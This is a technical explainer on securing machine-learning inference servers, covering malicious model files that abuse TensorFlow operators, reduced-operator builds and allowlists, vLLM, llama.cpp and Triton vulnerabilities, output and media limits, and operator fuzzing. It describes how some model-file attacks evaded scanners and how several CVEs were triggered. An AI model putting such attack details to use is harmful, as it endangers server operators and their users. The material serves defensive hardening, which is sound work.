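Even a bug-free operator can be dangerous if a model file can use it to reach the disk or the network. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for such operators. They identified its persistent functions, which TensorFlow saves in the model file and runs again on the user's machine, then used a language model to classify what each function could do. They found 1,083 persistent functions with five main capabilities and used 20 of them to build four test attacks. These leaked a file, exposed the victim's IP address, ran arbitrary code and gained shell access. Scans by Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, a tool that checks model files, detected none of the four.

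Scanners miss these attacks because they look for operators with suspicious names, such as ReadFile and WriteFile. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2026) searched TensorFlow 2.18.0 with an AI agent, checked the results by hand, and found operators with innocent purposes that can also access files or the network. One builds a dataset from a CSV file, another fills a lookup table from a text file, and a debugging operator can send a tensor to another machine. Their two demonstration attacks are weaker evidence than this list. Both depend on a Python function whose body TensorFlow does not save with the model, so the models would probably fail on any machine except the one where they were created.

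Monitoring a model while it runs can catch attacks that a scan of its file misses. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested RE-MOAT, a tool that monitors a process's requests to the operating system, on the four attacks that Zhu and colleagues had published, and it detected all four during inference. The approach suits these attacks because a model that has finished loading rarely needs to open files or connections. But a test on four known attacks can't show how many others the tool would miss, and an input that corrupts memory might not cause any unusual requests to the operating system.

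### Refuse code that comes with a model

A custom operator in TensorFlow is C++ code that registers a name, inputs and outputs with the runtime, as TensorFlow's *Create an op* explains. Loading its library runs compiled code with the server process's full permissions, and checking the model later cannot undo that. The model file usually contains only the operator's name, and the application has to load the library. Administrators can therefore refuse libraries from model publishers, or compile the few they need from source code they have reviewed.

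Some language models come with Python code as well as weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM are designed to run this code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Users who leave it off can't load models whose design the library does not yet support, and the instructions for such models often include turning it on. Some server features are also off by default, including vLLM's prompt embeddings and llama-server's idle unloading, so the flaws described earlier affect only servers where an administrator has enabled those features.

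### Build a runtime with only the needed operators

ONNX Runtime's developers provide scripts that work out which operators an application needs and leave the others out of the compiled program. ONNX Runtime's *Reduced operator config file* describes how to make the list:

1. The developer runs a script on a folder that contains every model the application will use. The script searches the folder and its subfolders and collects the operators in each model.
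2. The script writes the operators to a text file, grouped by the collection they belong to and its version. The line `ai.onnx;12;Add,Cast,Concat,Squeeze` allows four operators from version 12 of the standard collection.
3. The developer compiles ONNX Runtime with this file as an input. The build script generates new copies of the source files that register kernels, without the unused ones, and the compiler uses these copies instead of the originals.

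The list can also restrict data types, for example by limiting `Cast`, which converts numbers from one type to another, to the few types the models convert. This removes more compiled code but requires models in ONNX Runtime's ORT format, because ordinary ONNX files do not always contain the necessary type information. ONNX Runtime's *ORT model format* explains that the conversion script optimizes each model before it lists the operators. Optimization can merge several operators into one, so a list made from the original file could lack an operator that the optimized model needs.

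When this runtime loads a model, it searches for a kernel that matches each operator's name, version and data type. If the model contains an operator outside the list, the runtime reports that it could not find an implementation and rejects the model before any client data reaches it. LiteRT, Google's runtime for phones and other small devices, behaves similarly. In an example from TensorFlow's *Custom operators*, a model that uses an unregistered operator called Atan fails with the message "Encountered unresolved custom op: Atan" when the program allocates its tensors.

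Refusing an unsupported model can also end the whole process. ONNX Runtime's smallest builds let developers disable C++ exceptions, which pass errors back to the calling program. With exceptions disabled, the runtime logs the error and aborts. The documentation describes such errors as unlikely if the developer has already validated the model and its input. A server that loads models from its users can't assume this, so it should keep exceptions enabled. Otherwise, one unsupported model could stop the service for everyone.

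Other runtimes make the selection in different ways:

- **ExecuTorch**, PyTorch's runtime for phones and embedded devices, can take its operator list from a model file. For several models, PyTorch's tools merge the lists and then decide which kernels to register. The core library takes up about 50 kB without any operators.
- **LiteRT** finds kernels through an operator resolver, a table that the interpreter searches for each operator in the model. As Daniel Mangum shows in a tutorial on microcontrollers, a developer can add all the built-in operators or only chosen ones. Google's *Reduce LiteRT binary size* describes a build that makes this choice from a set of models. Operators from full TensorFlow come in an additional library, which a developer can leave out.
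- **TensorFlow** has selective registration, in which a tool reads a model's graph and writes a C++ header file that lists its operators and kernels.

Selective registration can remove too much or too little. In GitHub's *Tensorflow Generate "ops_to_register.h" Without Graph*, a developer who compiled TensorFlow 2.16.1 without a model graph from which to generate the operator list reports that the program lacked even NoOp, an operator that does nothing. Android's *Simplify (compile-time) selective registration* describes an older version in which disabling an operator but not its kernel stopped TensorFlow from registering the kernel at run time, but probably left the kernel, and any flaws in it, in the compiled program. A model could no longer reach those flaws by calling the kernel by name.

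A shorter operator list also has no effect until the build uses it. Ban (2022), in *Adds a minimal op-resolver for Rubidium's usage*, prepared a LiteRT resolver for two test models in Android and expected it to save about a megabyte. At the time, the actual classifier was still built with the resolver that includes all the built-in operators.

The documentation for ONNX Runtime, ExecuTorch and LiteRT presents reduced builds as a way to save space and includes no count of the flaws they remove. These builds improve security because they leave out code that may contain flaws, but how much they help depends on the models the runtime must support. A runtime for one image classifier may need a few dozen operators, while one that must accept any customer's model needs nearly all of them. Reduced builds also take more maintenance, because a team with its own build has to recompile it whenever a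 new model needs another operator or the runtime's developers publish a security fix.

### Check operators when a model loads

A team that uses the standard build can check the operators in each model file against an allowlist before loading it. The scripts for reduced builds can also produce this list. An image classifier may need only convolution, pooling, matrix multiplication, addition and a few similar operators. An allowlist of only these operators blocks the file and network operators that Zhu and colleagues used, even if whoever wrote it did not know that a lookup table can read files.

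The check has to cover every place a model can contain operators. TensorFlow stores functions beside the main graph, and ONNX places smaller graphs inside its operators for conditions and loops, so a program that reads only the top level would miss operators in these places. An operator's arguments can also make it do things its name doesn't suggest. TensorFlow's printing operator, for instance, can append to a file as well as write to the screen, so it should be on the list only if a model needs it.

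Unlike a reduced build, an allowlist leaves the unwanted code in the program. The program also has to parse the model file to find the operators, so the parser handles untrusted data before the allowlist can reject anything.

### A video decoder deep inside vLLM

vLLM passes videos to other libraries for decoding. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) traces the path from vLLM to OpenCV, an image-processing library, and from there to a copy of the video software FFmpeg 5.1 inside OpenCV's package. That copy had a heap overflow in its decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also occur inside video files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies the decoder flaw as CVE-2025-9951. An administrator who updated the operating system's FFmpeg would not have fixed it, because OpenCV used its own copy.

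CVE-2026-22778 combines this overflow with a flaw in how vLLM handled errors from Pillow, a Python library for still images. Some of Pillow's error messages contained a memory address, and vLLM passed them on to the client. Using both flaws, a client could run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1.

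Only servers with a model that accepts video were exposed. A default vLLM installation requires no login, and setting an API key did not keep attackers out, because one route to the model worked without the key. Many of these models also accept text and images, and some administrators use them only for text and images. Unless the model sets a lower limit, vLLM allows 999 items of each media type per prompt, so such a server accepts videos that none of its users need to send.

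An administrator can set vLLM's video limit to 0, or turn off all media with the `language_model_only` setting. In its current code, vLLM checks the number of items against the limit as it adds each one to a request, before downloading or decoding it. With a limit of 0, it therefore rejects a video before FFmpeg receives any of it. If the affected versions followed the same order, a video limit of 0 would have blocked the overflow. It would not have stopped the address leak if images were still enabled, but the leak alone gives an attacker no control over the server.

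Red Hat lists no mitigation that meets its criteria, which include suitability for most installations. Customers who need video had to update, because turning it off would not help them.

The same setting would probably have prevented a later problem. Intruder, a security company, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.19.0. A client could send a video as thousands of separate JPEG frames, bypass the limit on the number of frames, and make the server run out of memory. Installing 0.14.1 to fix the FFmpeg problem did not remove this flaw, but a server that rejected all video would not have decoded the frames.

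vLLM does not apply a limit of 0 to precomputed media embeddings if the administrator has enabled them, and its documentation warns that an embedding with the wrong shape may crash the engine. A separate setting, `allow_embeds`, can be used to reject embeddings for individual media types. A limit of 0 also doesn't stop the placeholder crashes that Ding and colleagues found, because the prompts that caused them contained no video to count.

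Servers that need video can decode it in a separate process that returns only pixels. The main server can then check the result's shape and byte count as it would for any other tensor. The Dynamo server rejects all media unless the administrator starts it with `--enable-multimodal`, according to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*. It can also encode images and videos in a separate worker. This protects the main server only if the worker also does the decoding and has fewer permissions.

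### An optional backend in Triton

The Triton Inference Server uses interchangeable backends to run different kinds of models. One backend runs DALI, NVIDIA's library for decoding and preparing images, video and audio. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23268* (2025) records an input-validation flaw in the DALI backend that could lead to code execution in all versions before 25.07.

The severity score is 8.0, but Tenable's *CVE-2025-23268* (2025) rates the attack as complex and lists high privileges as a requirement. This suggests that an ordinary client sending an image could not have exploited the flaw, though the public entries do not name the faulty input. Triton keeps each backend in its own library, so administrators whose models do not use DALI can avoid the flaw by leaving that backend out of their installation.

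Leaving out DALI would not have removed the need for the update. The *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* from AhnLab, a South Korean security company, lists three other Triton flaws from the same month, September 2025. Two were in the Python backend, which many more deployments need than need DALI, and fixing all three required updating to version 25.08.

### What stripping a container removes

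Administrators often install machine-learning software as a container image, a package that includes an application and the files it depends on. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of such an image is unnecessary. The researchers set up 15 TensorFlow or PyTorch containers, each for one task, such as training an image classifier or serving a language model. A tool called Cimplifier recorded which files each container opened during its task, and the researchers deleted the rest. They used the vulnerability scanner Grype to list the known vulnerabilities (CVEs) in each original image, and checked which of the affected files remained after the deletion.

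The smaller images had between 66% and 99% fewer CVEs. Four of the 15 show how much the results varied:

| Image and task | Size removed | All CVEs, before and after | Critical CVEs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Serving, serving BERT | 73% | 887 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| PyTorch, fine-tuning BERT | 80% | 390 → 20 | 4 → 3 |
| TensorFlow, fine-tuning BERT | 65% | 1,612 → 425 | 13 → 12 |
| NVIDIA's TensorFlow image, fine-tuning BERT | 76% | 2,611 → 897 | 41 → 27 |

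*BERT is a language model from 2018.*

The total number of CVEs across the 15 containers, some of which share the same base image, fell by 76%, from 19,977 to 4,713, but the number of critical CVEs fell by only 21%, from 250 to 197.

Clients could never have reached much of the removed code. In another TensorFlow Serving container, which served an image classifier, the CVE count also fell from 887 to 8. Of the 879 CVEs removed, 462 were assigned to linux-libc-dev, a package of header files for compiling programs that use the Linux kernel. A container runs on its host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that a scanner assigns to these files is not in any code the container runs. Deleting the package shortens the scanner's report, which saves administrators time, but it does not stop an attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a request could reach any of the other flaws.

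Cimplifier strips containers by keeping or deleting whole files. The compiled libraries of machine-learning frameworks can be hundreds of megabytes, and a container that uses one function in a library keeps all of it. Stripping a container this way therefore does little about unused TensorFlow operators, which a reduced build can remove. Zhang and colleagues found few reported CVEs in machine-learning packages compared with general ones, and they leave open whether the code is safer or has had less scrutiny. The container images they studied held software from 2020 to 2022, so the counts are weak evidence about current images.

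The researchers compared three stripped containers with the originals and found the same accuracy and almost identical running times. They had to modify Cimplifier, the tool that stripped the containers, because it overlooked files in more complex tasks. DockerSlim, another tool they tried, deleted GPU libraries that the containers needed. A stripped container may lack files that the recorded task didn't use. For example, if that task included PNG images but no JPEG ones, the tool could delete a separate JPEG library, and a client that sent a JPEG would get an error.

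## Do limits on output prevent memory corruption or only exhaustion?

Output limits cap how much text a server generates and how much media it decodes for one request. They mostly prevent exhaustion, in which the server runs out of memory or time because a client asks for too much of something valid. They do less to prevent memory corruption, which usually takes only one invalid value, and that value can occur in the first token of a short answer.

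### How much memory an answer takes

For each token, every layer of a language model produces numbers called keys and values, which the engine keeps in its key-value cache. Each layer has several key-value heads, and each head produces one key and one value of a fixed size. One token therefore takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

In a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of cache, or 128 KiB. An answer of 4,096 tokens takes 512 MiB, and 16 such answers take 8 GiB. Prompt tokens take the same amount of memory each, but several answers to one prompt can share that part of the cache.

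vLLM reserves GPU memory for the cache in advance. By default, it uses up to 90% of the GPU's memory for the model's weights, intermediate results and cache together, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. If 40 GiB of that remains for the cache, it can hold 327,680 tokens of the example model, or 80 answers of 4,096 tokens.

The `max_model_len` setting caps the combined length of the prompt and answer, and `max_num_seqs` caps the number of sequences the engine processes at once. The blog post *vLLM parameters* (2025) gives 128 as the default for `max_num_seqs`. But 128 answers of 4,096 tokens need 524,288 tokens of cache, so the example server could run out of space even with both limits in force.

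A full cache slows the server down without crashing it. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains that the engine can preempt a request, freeing its part of the cache and recomputing the request later. New requests may also have to wait. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes how vLLM's scheduler admits them in order of arrival, so a few long answers can hold up many short ones. Lower caps on answer length and on simultaneous sequences reduce the demand for cache space. A client can still send more requests, so a public server also needs a limit on requests per client.

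### Where each limit applies

Output takes up main memory as well as GPU memory, and a limit on one does not necessarily protect the other.

| What the limit caps | Where the server applies it | Memory it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | In the engine, during generation | One sequence's share of the GPU cache |
| Sequences running at once | In the scheduler | Total demand for the GPU cache |
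| Completions per request | In the API server, before the engine | Copies of the request in main memory |
| Decoded size of media | In the media loader, before or during decoding | Pixels, sound samples and embeddings |
| Compiled grammars | In the grammar compiler's cache | Main memory that stays in use between requests |
| Size of the reply | In the code that turns tokens into a reply | Text and token scores in main memory |

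### Too many completions

The `n` field in a request sets how many answers the client wants to one prompt. OSV's *vLLM*, an advisory from April 2026, reports that vLLM set no upper limit on `n` (CVE-2026-34756). vLLM checked only that `n` was at least 1, then copied the request object once for each answer. It made these copies in main memory before they reached the scheduler, so `max_num_seqs` could not limit them. One request with an enormous `n` could fill the machine's memory until the operating system killed the server. Until then, the copying loop blocked all other connections, including monitoring health checks. The flaw affected every version from 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.19.0.

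vLLM now rejects a request if `n` exceeds `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES`, which is 16,384 by default. That keeps the number of copies manageable. It does much less for the GPU, because 16,384 answers of 4,096 tokens would need 8 TiB of cache in the example model, and the engine would have to work through them in batches. The security guide from vLLM suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. With a limit of 64, the answers need at most 32 GiB and fit in the example's 40 GiB cache.

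The same mistake had already appeared in another request field, `best_of`, which makes the server generate several answers and return the best. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8939* (2024) describes a denial of service through that field. The mistake appeared again in the list of prompts that a client can send in one completion request. According to NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in its packages, vLLM accepted a list of any length from version 0.19.0 until 0.26.0 and set up a separate generator and response slot for each prompt. The release that capped `n` therefore still let clients request an unlimited number of answers. The total is the number of prompts times `n`, so a server has to cap both factors or their product.

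Some administrators enforce these limits in a reverse proxy, but the proxy cannot limit traffic that bypasses it, such as requests to vLLM's optional gRPC port. That port has no authentication, and according to vLLM's guide, anyone who can reach it can submit unbounded generation requests.

### Media that grows when decoded

A cap on upload size does little to limit how much memory the decoded media will need. OSV's *vLLM* (2026) gives measurements for an audio file that passed vLLM's 25 MB upload limit (CVE-2026-54233). The file held about 8.7 hours of sound in the Opus format at a very low bit rate. Decoding it produced about 5.7 GB of samples, and joining them into one array required a second block of memory, which brought the peak to about 14.9 GB. vLLM also limited audio clips to 30 seconds, but it applied that limit only after decoding the whole file.

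The decoder therefore has to count its output as it works and stop once it reaches the limit. vLLM's guide now lists a maximum duration of 600 seconds and a separate maximum of 256 MiB of decoded samples. The second limit is necessary because the duration is calculated by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate, which comes from the file's header. If the header gives 100 times the true rate, the recording appears to last a hundredth as long and passes the duration check, but the number of decoded bytes stays the same.

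Even an upload limit can be checked too late. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026), vLLM versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read an entire audio upload into memory before comparing its size with the 25 MB limit. A server should count the bytes as they arrive, as vLLM's current guide says vLLM does for media it downloads from a link.

vLLM had a suitable limit for video but applied it on only one path, which caused the JPEG-frame flaw described earlier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) explains that the function for ordinary video files used a default limit of 32 frames, but the function for videos sent as separate JPEG images never checked the number of frames. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) describes the same missing limit in the same function, so the two CVE numbers almost certainly refer to one flaw.

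Limiting the size of each item doesn't cap total memory use unless the number of items is also limited. vLLM rejects images of more than 178,956,970 pixels, but by default it accepts up to 999 images per prompt. An image at the pixel limit takes about 683 MiB at four bytes per pixel, so 100 of them would take about 67 GiB if the server held them all in memory at once.

Setting any of these size limits to 0 turns the check off, whereas setting the limit on videos per prompt to 0 makes vLLM reject every video.

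Prompt embeddings are the clearest example of how expansion limits can prevent memory exhaustion but not invalid writes. A sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that needs hundreds of gigabytes in dense form. The current guide, unlike an earlier version, lists a 2 GiB limit on the dense size, which vLLM checks before the conversion. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per row, this limit allows 262,144 rows. The earlier example of an invalid write, a tensor of 10 such rows with an entry for row 12, takes only 80 KiB in dense form and passes, so vLLM still needs the index check.

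### Memory and time that no token limit bounds

Clients can ask for answers in a fixed structure, for instance by sending a JSON schema. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) describes how XGrammar, the library that vLLM uses for this by default, cached every compiled grammar in main memory. A client could send many tiny requests, each with a new schema, until no memory was left. No limit on a single request would have helped, because each request could ask for only one token. The cache needs a maximum size and a rule for removing old entries.

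Changing the default library did not protect servers running vLLM's older V0 engine, because clients could still select XGrammar in their requests. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.5 until it was fixed in 0.8.4.

Compiling a grammar can also take too long. Before version 0.24.0, vLLM passed a client's regular expression, a pattern that the answer must match, to the compiler without a time limit. According to NixOS, some patterns made the number of states grow exponentially and could hang a worker indefinitely. A cap on answer length doesn't prevent this because the delay comes before the first token.

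Limits on generation also fail to protect code that handles output the server did not generate. vLLM's "derender" endpoints turn token numbers from a client into a finished reply, so that different machines can generate the tokens and prepare the text. NixOS's *vLLM* explains that these endpoints processed the client's data before vLLM applied its limits on tokens, sequences or response size. A client could therefore use up excessive memory and processor time and produce oversized replies. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) dates the public record to 17 August 2026, and version 0.26.0 contains the fix. According to the current guide, an ordinary vLLM server offers these endpoints only if the administrator sets `VLLM_ENABLE_SCALE_OUT_ENDPOINTS` to 1.

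All of these vLLM flaws can slow down or crash a server. None of the advisories reports that a client could use these flaws to read or alter another user's data.

### An invalid token in the middle of an answer

A different vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-54234, did involve an invalid index. It arose in speculative decoding, an optional way to speed up generation. A small drafter proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together. When the main model rejects a proposal, the engine picks a replacement, called a recovered token.

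OSV's *vLLM has Remote DoS via Invalid Recovered Token Reinjection* (2026) traces the error in a version of the Qwen3 model. The vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, numbered 0 to 151,935. Under a particular mix of overlapping requests, the following happened:

1. The engine picked 151,936 as a recovered token, one more than the largest valid number.
2. The code that prepares the next step replaced it with −1, which the engine also uses to fill unused positions in its lists of tokens.
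3. The engine treated this −1 as a real token and gave it to the drafter as input.
4. The model used −1 in its calculations, and an assertion on the GPU stopped the worker.

Row 151,936 would begin exactly where the embedding table ends, and row −1 would begin before its start. The assertion stopped the service for every client until someone restarted the worker. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and lists no effect on confidentiality or integrity.

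Checks on incoming requests could not have caught this, because all the requests were valid, including their token numbers. The engine could have caught it by checking that each newly chosen token t satisfies 0 ≤ t < 151,936 before using it as input. If the check fails, the engine needs to end only the affected request. The second step already had the vocabulary size, so it could have reported an error.

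A length limit might have reduced the number of opportunities for the error, but even a short answer could contain the invalid token. Turning off speculative decoding, which would have slowed generation, or installing version 0.24.0, which contains the fix, would have made the flaw unreachable. OSV lists 0.17.1 as the first affected version, but that is the only version the reporter tested. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234* includes every version before 0.24.0, which is the safer assumption for someone running an older release.

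A miscalculated buffer size has also caused a crash in speculative decoding. Cybersecurity Help's *Incorrect Calculation of Buffer Size in vLLM* (2026) attributes the crash to requests with penalty parameters, which discourage a model from repeating itself. Here too, the crash did not require a request for an unusually long answer.

### Text to tokens and back

llama.cpp's CVE-2025-49847 looks like a flaw that an output limit should affect, because it occurs when the runtime turns tokens into text. As described earlier, the code converted the length of a token's text to a signed 32-bit integer, so a very large length became negative and passed the size check. The advisory from llama.cpp (2025) lists the places that call this code. They include the model loader, which converts every token in the vocabulary. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory before any client connected, and an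 output limit of zero would have changed nothing.

A limit on the length of each vocabulary entry would have blocked this flaw, which occurs only when an entry exceeds 2,147,483,647 bytes. Real tokens are rarely longer than a few dozen bytes, so the loader could reject any entry above, say, 64 KiB.

The advisory's suggested fix compares the two lengths as unsigned numbers, which stops the invalid copy. But the suggested code still converts the length to 32 bits when it reports that the buffer is too small. It is supposed to return a negative number, but for an entry of 3,000,000,000 bytes it would return +1,294,967,296, which a calling function could read as the number of bytes copied. Rejecting oversized entries before any conversion avoids both problems. Build b5662 was the first with the developers' fix.

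The other flaw, CVE-2025-52566, was in the opposite conversion, from text to tokens. This happens before the model generates anything, so an output limit would not have helped here either, but an input limit might have. The GCVE record attributes the overflow to a comparison between signed and unsigned sizes but gives no minimum length for the text. If this conversion failed in the same way as the other one, the text would have had to produce more than two billion tokens, and capping requests at a few megabytes would have made the flaw unreachable. Installing build b5721 or later is more reliable than depending on that guess.

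### When a length limit can stop an invalid write

A length limit can prevent memory corruption if the invalid access happens only after a count exceeds the limit, as in a llama-server flaw. When a conversation fills the model's context, the space for its prompt and answer, the server can discard some old tokens and continue. A request field called `n_discard` sets the number to discard. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, explains that the server accepted negative values for this field. Once the context was full, a negative value reversed the range of tokens to discard and led to writes outside the allocated memory, which could cause a crash or allow remote code execution.

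The faulty code ran only after the server had filled its context. If the context holds 8,192 tokens, a server or proxy that allows at most 4,096 tokens of prompt and 2,048 of answer would keep every request from filling it. Capping only the answer would not be enough, because a long prompt can nearly fill the context by itself. The server or proxy also has to apply the caps to every request, since an attacker will not choose a low limit.

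CIRCL's January 2026 record lists no fix, so a length limit could have served as a temporary defence. Rejecting negative values at the proxy would have been simpler, though, and would not have shortened any answers. llama.cpp's developers later made the server replace a negative value with 0, which makes it choose the number of tokens automatically.

Limits on counts can also keep a size calculation from overflowing. Suppose a server allows at most 2^14 completions of at most 2^17 tokens, and each token takes 2^17 bytes of cache. The total is at most 2^48 bytes, which fits in a 64-bit integer but not in a 32-bit one. The function that multiplies these numbers should still check for overflow, because another program may call it without applying the server's limits.

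## How does fuzzing of operators work, and what has it found?

PyTorch and TensorFlow each have well over a thousand functions that pass their arguments to compiled kernels. To add missing checks, a developer first has to find the kernels that lack them, and reading all that code by hand takes too long. Fuzzing automates part of the search by calling these functions with many generated inputs.

### The coverage-guided loop

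Many fuzzers, including the widely used libFuzzer, are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the program each input executes and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code. To prepare, a developer compiles the library with extra instructions that record every branch the program takes. The developer also writes a harness, the small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into a valid call. The fuzzer then repeats these steps:

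1. It takes an input from its queue, which starts with a few simple inputs called seeds.
2. It mutates the input, for example by changing one byte or inserting a few more.
3. The harness converts the bytes into arguments and calls the function.
4. If the call took a branch that no earlier input had taken, the fuzzer adds the new input to the queue.
5. If the program crashes, or a sanitizer stops it and prints a report, the fuzzer saves the input for a developer to examine.

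Coverage feedback lets the fuzzer get past a series of checks one at a time. Suppose a function checks a tensor's rank and then its data type. Once a mutation produces the right rank, the fuzzer keeps that input and varies its data type.

The sanitizer matters because many invalid accesses don't crash the program. AddressSanitizer, a common tool for CPU code, surrounds each block of memory with a guard zone and adds a check before every memory access. If the program touches a guard zone, the sanitizer stops it and reports the line of code and the size of the access. AddressSanitizer can miss an access that jumps over the guard zone into another valid block. GPU kernels need a separate tool, such as NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer.

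### Why random bytes rarely make a valid call

This loop works well for an image decoder, which takes a string of bytes as input. But an operator takes several arguments that must agree with one another. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) uses TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution as an example. Its input must have four dimensions and one of six data types. The filter must also have four dimensions, and the size of one of them must match the number of channels in the input. The operator also takes four strides, the steps by which the filter moves, and the first and last must be 1.

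If a simple harness read the data type, the two ranks and those two strides from one random byte each, the chance of getting all five right would be 6 in 256^5, or about one in 180 billion. Coverage feedback improves the odds, but the fuzzer would still spend most of its time failing argument checks and would rarely reach the kernel.

A better harness has the rules built in. Qin and colleagues' tool, FlashFuzz, has a language model write a C++ harness for each function. The model receives the function's documentation, a template and helper functions that turn bytes into tensors. If the harness doesn't compile or calls the wrong function, FlashFuzz adds a description of the problem to the prompt and tries again. For the convolution, the harness converts any byte into one of the six types, always sets both ranks to 4 and the outer strides to 1, and copies the number of channels from the input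 to the filter.

### One input for fmod

PyTorch's `fmod` function divides each element of a tensor by a number, or by the matching element of another tensor, and returns the remainders. In the example from Qin and colleagues, the harness reads the fuzzer's bytes like this:

| Bytes | Content | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 mod 12 = 7 | Data type 7, float32 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | Two dimensions |
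| 3–10 | Two four-byte integers | Each mod 16 | Shape (3, 4) |
| 11–58 | 48 bytes | 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 | Twelve four-byte numbers |

*"a mod b" is the remainder after dividing a by b.*

The harness uses remainders so that any byte value produces a valid setting. For example, it supports 12 data types, so it divides the first byte by 12 and uses the remainder to choose one.

Changing one byte can change the tensor's data type or shape. If the fuzzer raises the first byte from 19 to 20, the remainder becomes 8, which selects int8. Each element now takes one byte, so the harness fills the tensor from 12 bytes instead of 48, and its values change too. If the fuzzer instead raises the second byte from 10 to 11, the tensor gets a third dimension. The harness reads that dimension's length from the next four bytes, which previously held the first element. In the example, the shape becomes (3, 4, 2),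 and the tensor needs 96 bytes for its 24 elements. FlashFuzz limits each input to 128 bytes and sets any missing elements to 1.

Fuzzing with this harness showed that `fmod` crashed with an arithmetic exception when the divisor was a particular large negative integer. PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug, which can stop a process but does not corrupt memory.

The rules that make a harness efficient also restrict what it can find. Here every dimension is below 16, so the largest tensor has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 elements. That is too small to cause the size overflows described earlier, which need billions of bytes. The convolution harness always gives the filter the right number of channels, so it would never reveal a missing check on that number.

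### How FlashFuzz performed

FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the failed harnesses did not compile or link.

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with three other fuzzers, giving each ten minutes per function. ACETest derives input rules from a kernel's error-handling code, PathFinder infers which conditions lead to each branch, and TitanFuzz uses a language model to write test programs. Each comparison covered only functions that both tools support, so FlashFuzz has a different total in each row.

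| Compared with | PyTorch crashes, FlashFuzz and rival | TensorFlow crashes, FlashFuzz and rival |
|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 5 and 0 | 21 and 3 |
| PathFinder | 5 and 0 | 16 and 5 |
| TitanFuzz | 17 and 1 | 25 and 13 |

According to the paper's summary, FlashFuzz's advantage in branch coverage was up to 101–213%. On TensorFlow, though, it led TitanFuzz only marginally throughout, and its lead over ACETest was marginal after the first three minutes. It still found almost twice as many TensorFlow crashes as TitanFuzz, although the crash test used a newer version than the coverage test. Much of the advantage probably comes from speed. FlashFuzz needs a language model only to write the harness, and it generated 244 million PyTorch inputs while TitanFuzz generated about 207,000.

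The helper functions mattered more than the documentation for finding crashes. In a test on 100 functions from each framework, FlashFuzz found 11 crashes with or without the documentation in the prompt, although removing it lowered the share of valid inputs by about 30 percentage points. FlashFuzz found no crashes without the helper functions.

The researchers then ran each harness for eight hours on PyTorch 2.7.0 and TensorFlow 2.19.0 and reported 47 problems. PyTorch's developers rejected four, and one was a duplicate. The other 42 were new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. The developers had confirmed 41 and fixed eight by the time of the paper.

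Many of the 42 bugs were not memory errors. Fourteen were differences between the CPU and GPU versions of an operator, and seven were arithmetic exceptions. Another made PyTorch use far too much memory because its `combinations` function generated every ordered arrangement of the input before discarding duplicates. For combinations of length 10 from 11 numbers, with repeats allowed, it tried to build 11^10 arrangements, or about 26 billion, to return 184,756 results. Eight bugs were segmentation faults, in which the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it may not use.

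### IvySyn: mutate at the kernel, then reproduce from Python

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022) at Brown and Columbia universities developed IvySyn, a fuzzer that needs no separate harness for each function. It wraps each kernel and runs the framework's own unit tests. When a test reaches a kernel, the wrapper receives valid arguments, and the C++ code specifies their types. IvySyn then replaces these arguments with values from a prepared pool, such as empty tensors, random dimensions and extremely large or negative numbers. The researchers chose these values after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and PyTorch bug reports.

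A kernel may crash on arguments that the layers above it would reject, so a crash in the kernel alone doesn't prove that anyone can cause it. IvySyn therefore uses the framework's own table linking Python functions to kernels to write a short Python program with the same arguments, then runs it to see whether the crash recurs. The researchers fuzzed 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11 and found crashes in 184 of them. IvySyn reproduced 135 from Python, which took less than three seconds in total. Of the 49 it could not reproduce, 31 were in PyTorch kernels that had no Python function leading to them.

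The work helped developers fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVEs.

IvySyn uses no coverage feedback. Christou and colleagues compared it with Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer that Google built and uses on TensorFlow. They ran both on 308 TensorFlow and 283 PyTorch kernels for up to 20 minutes per kernel, and repeated the test five times. They also built a stronger version of Atheris that received the argument types from IvySyn.

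| Fuzzer | Knows the argument types | Uses coverage | TensorFlow crashes | PyTorch crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheris | No | Yes | 47 | 9 |
| Atheris with types | Yes | Yes | 64 | 18 |
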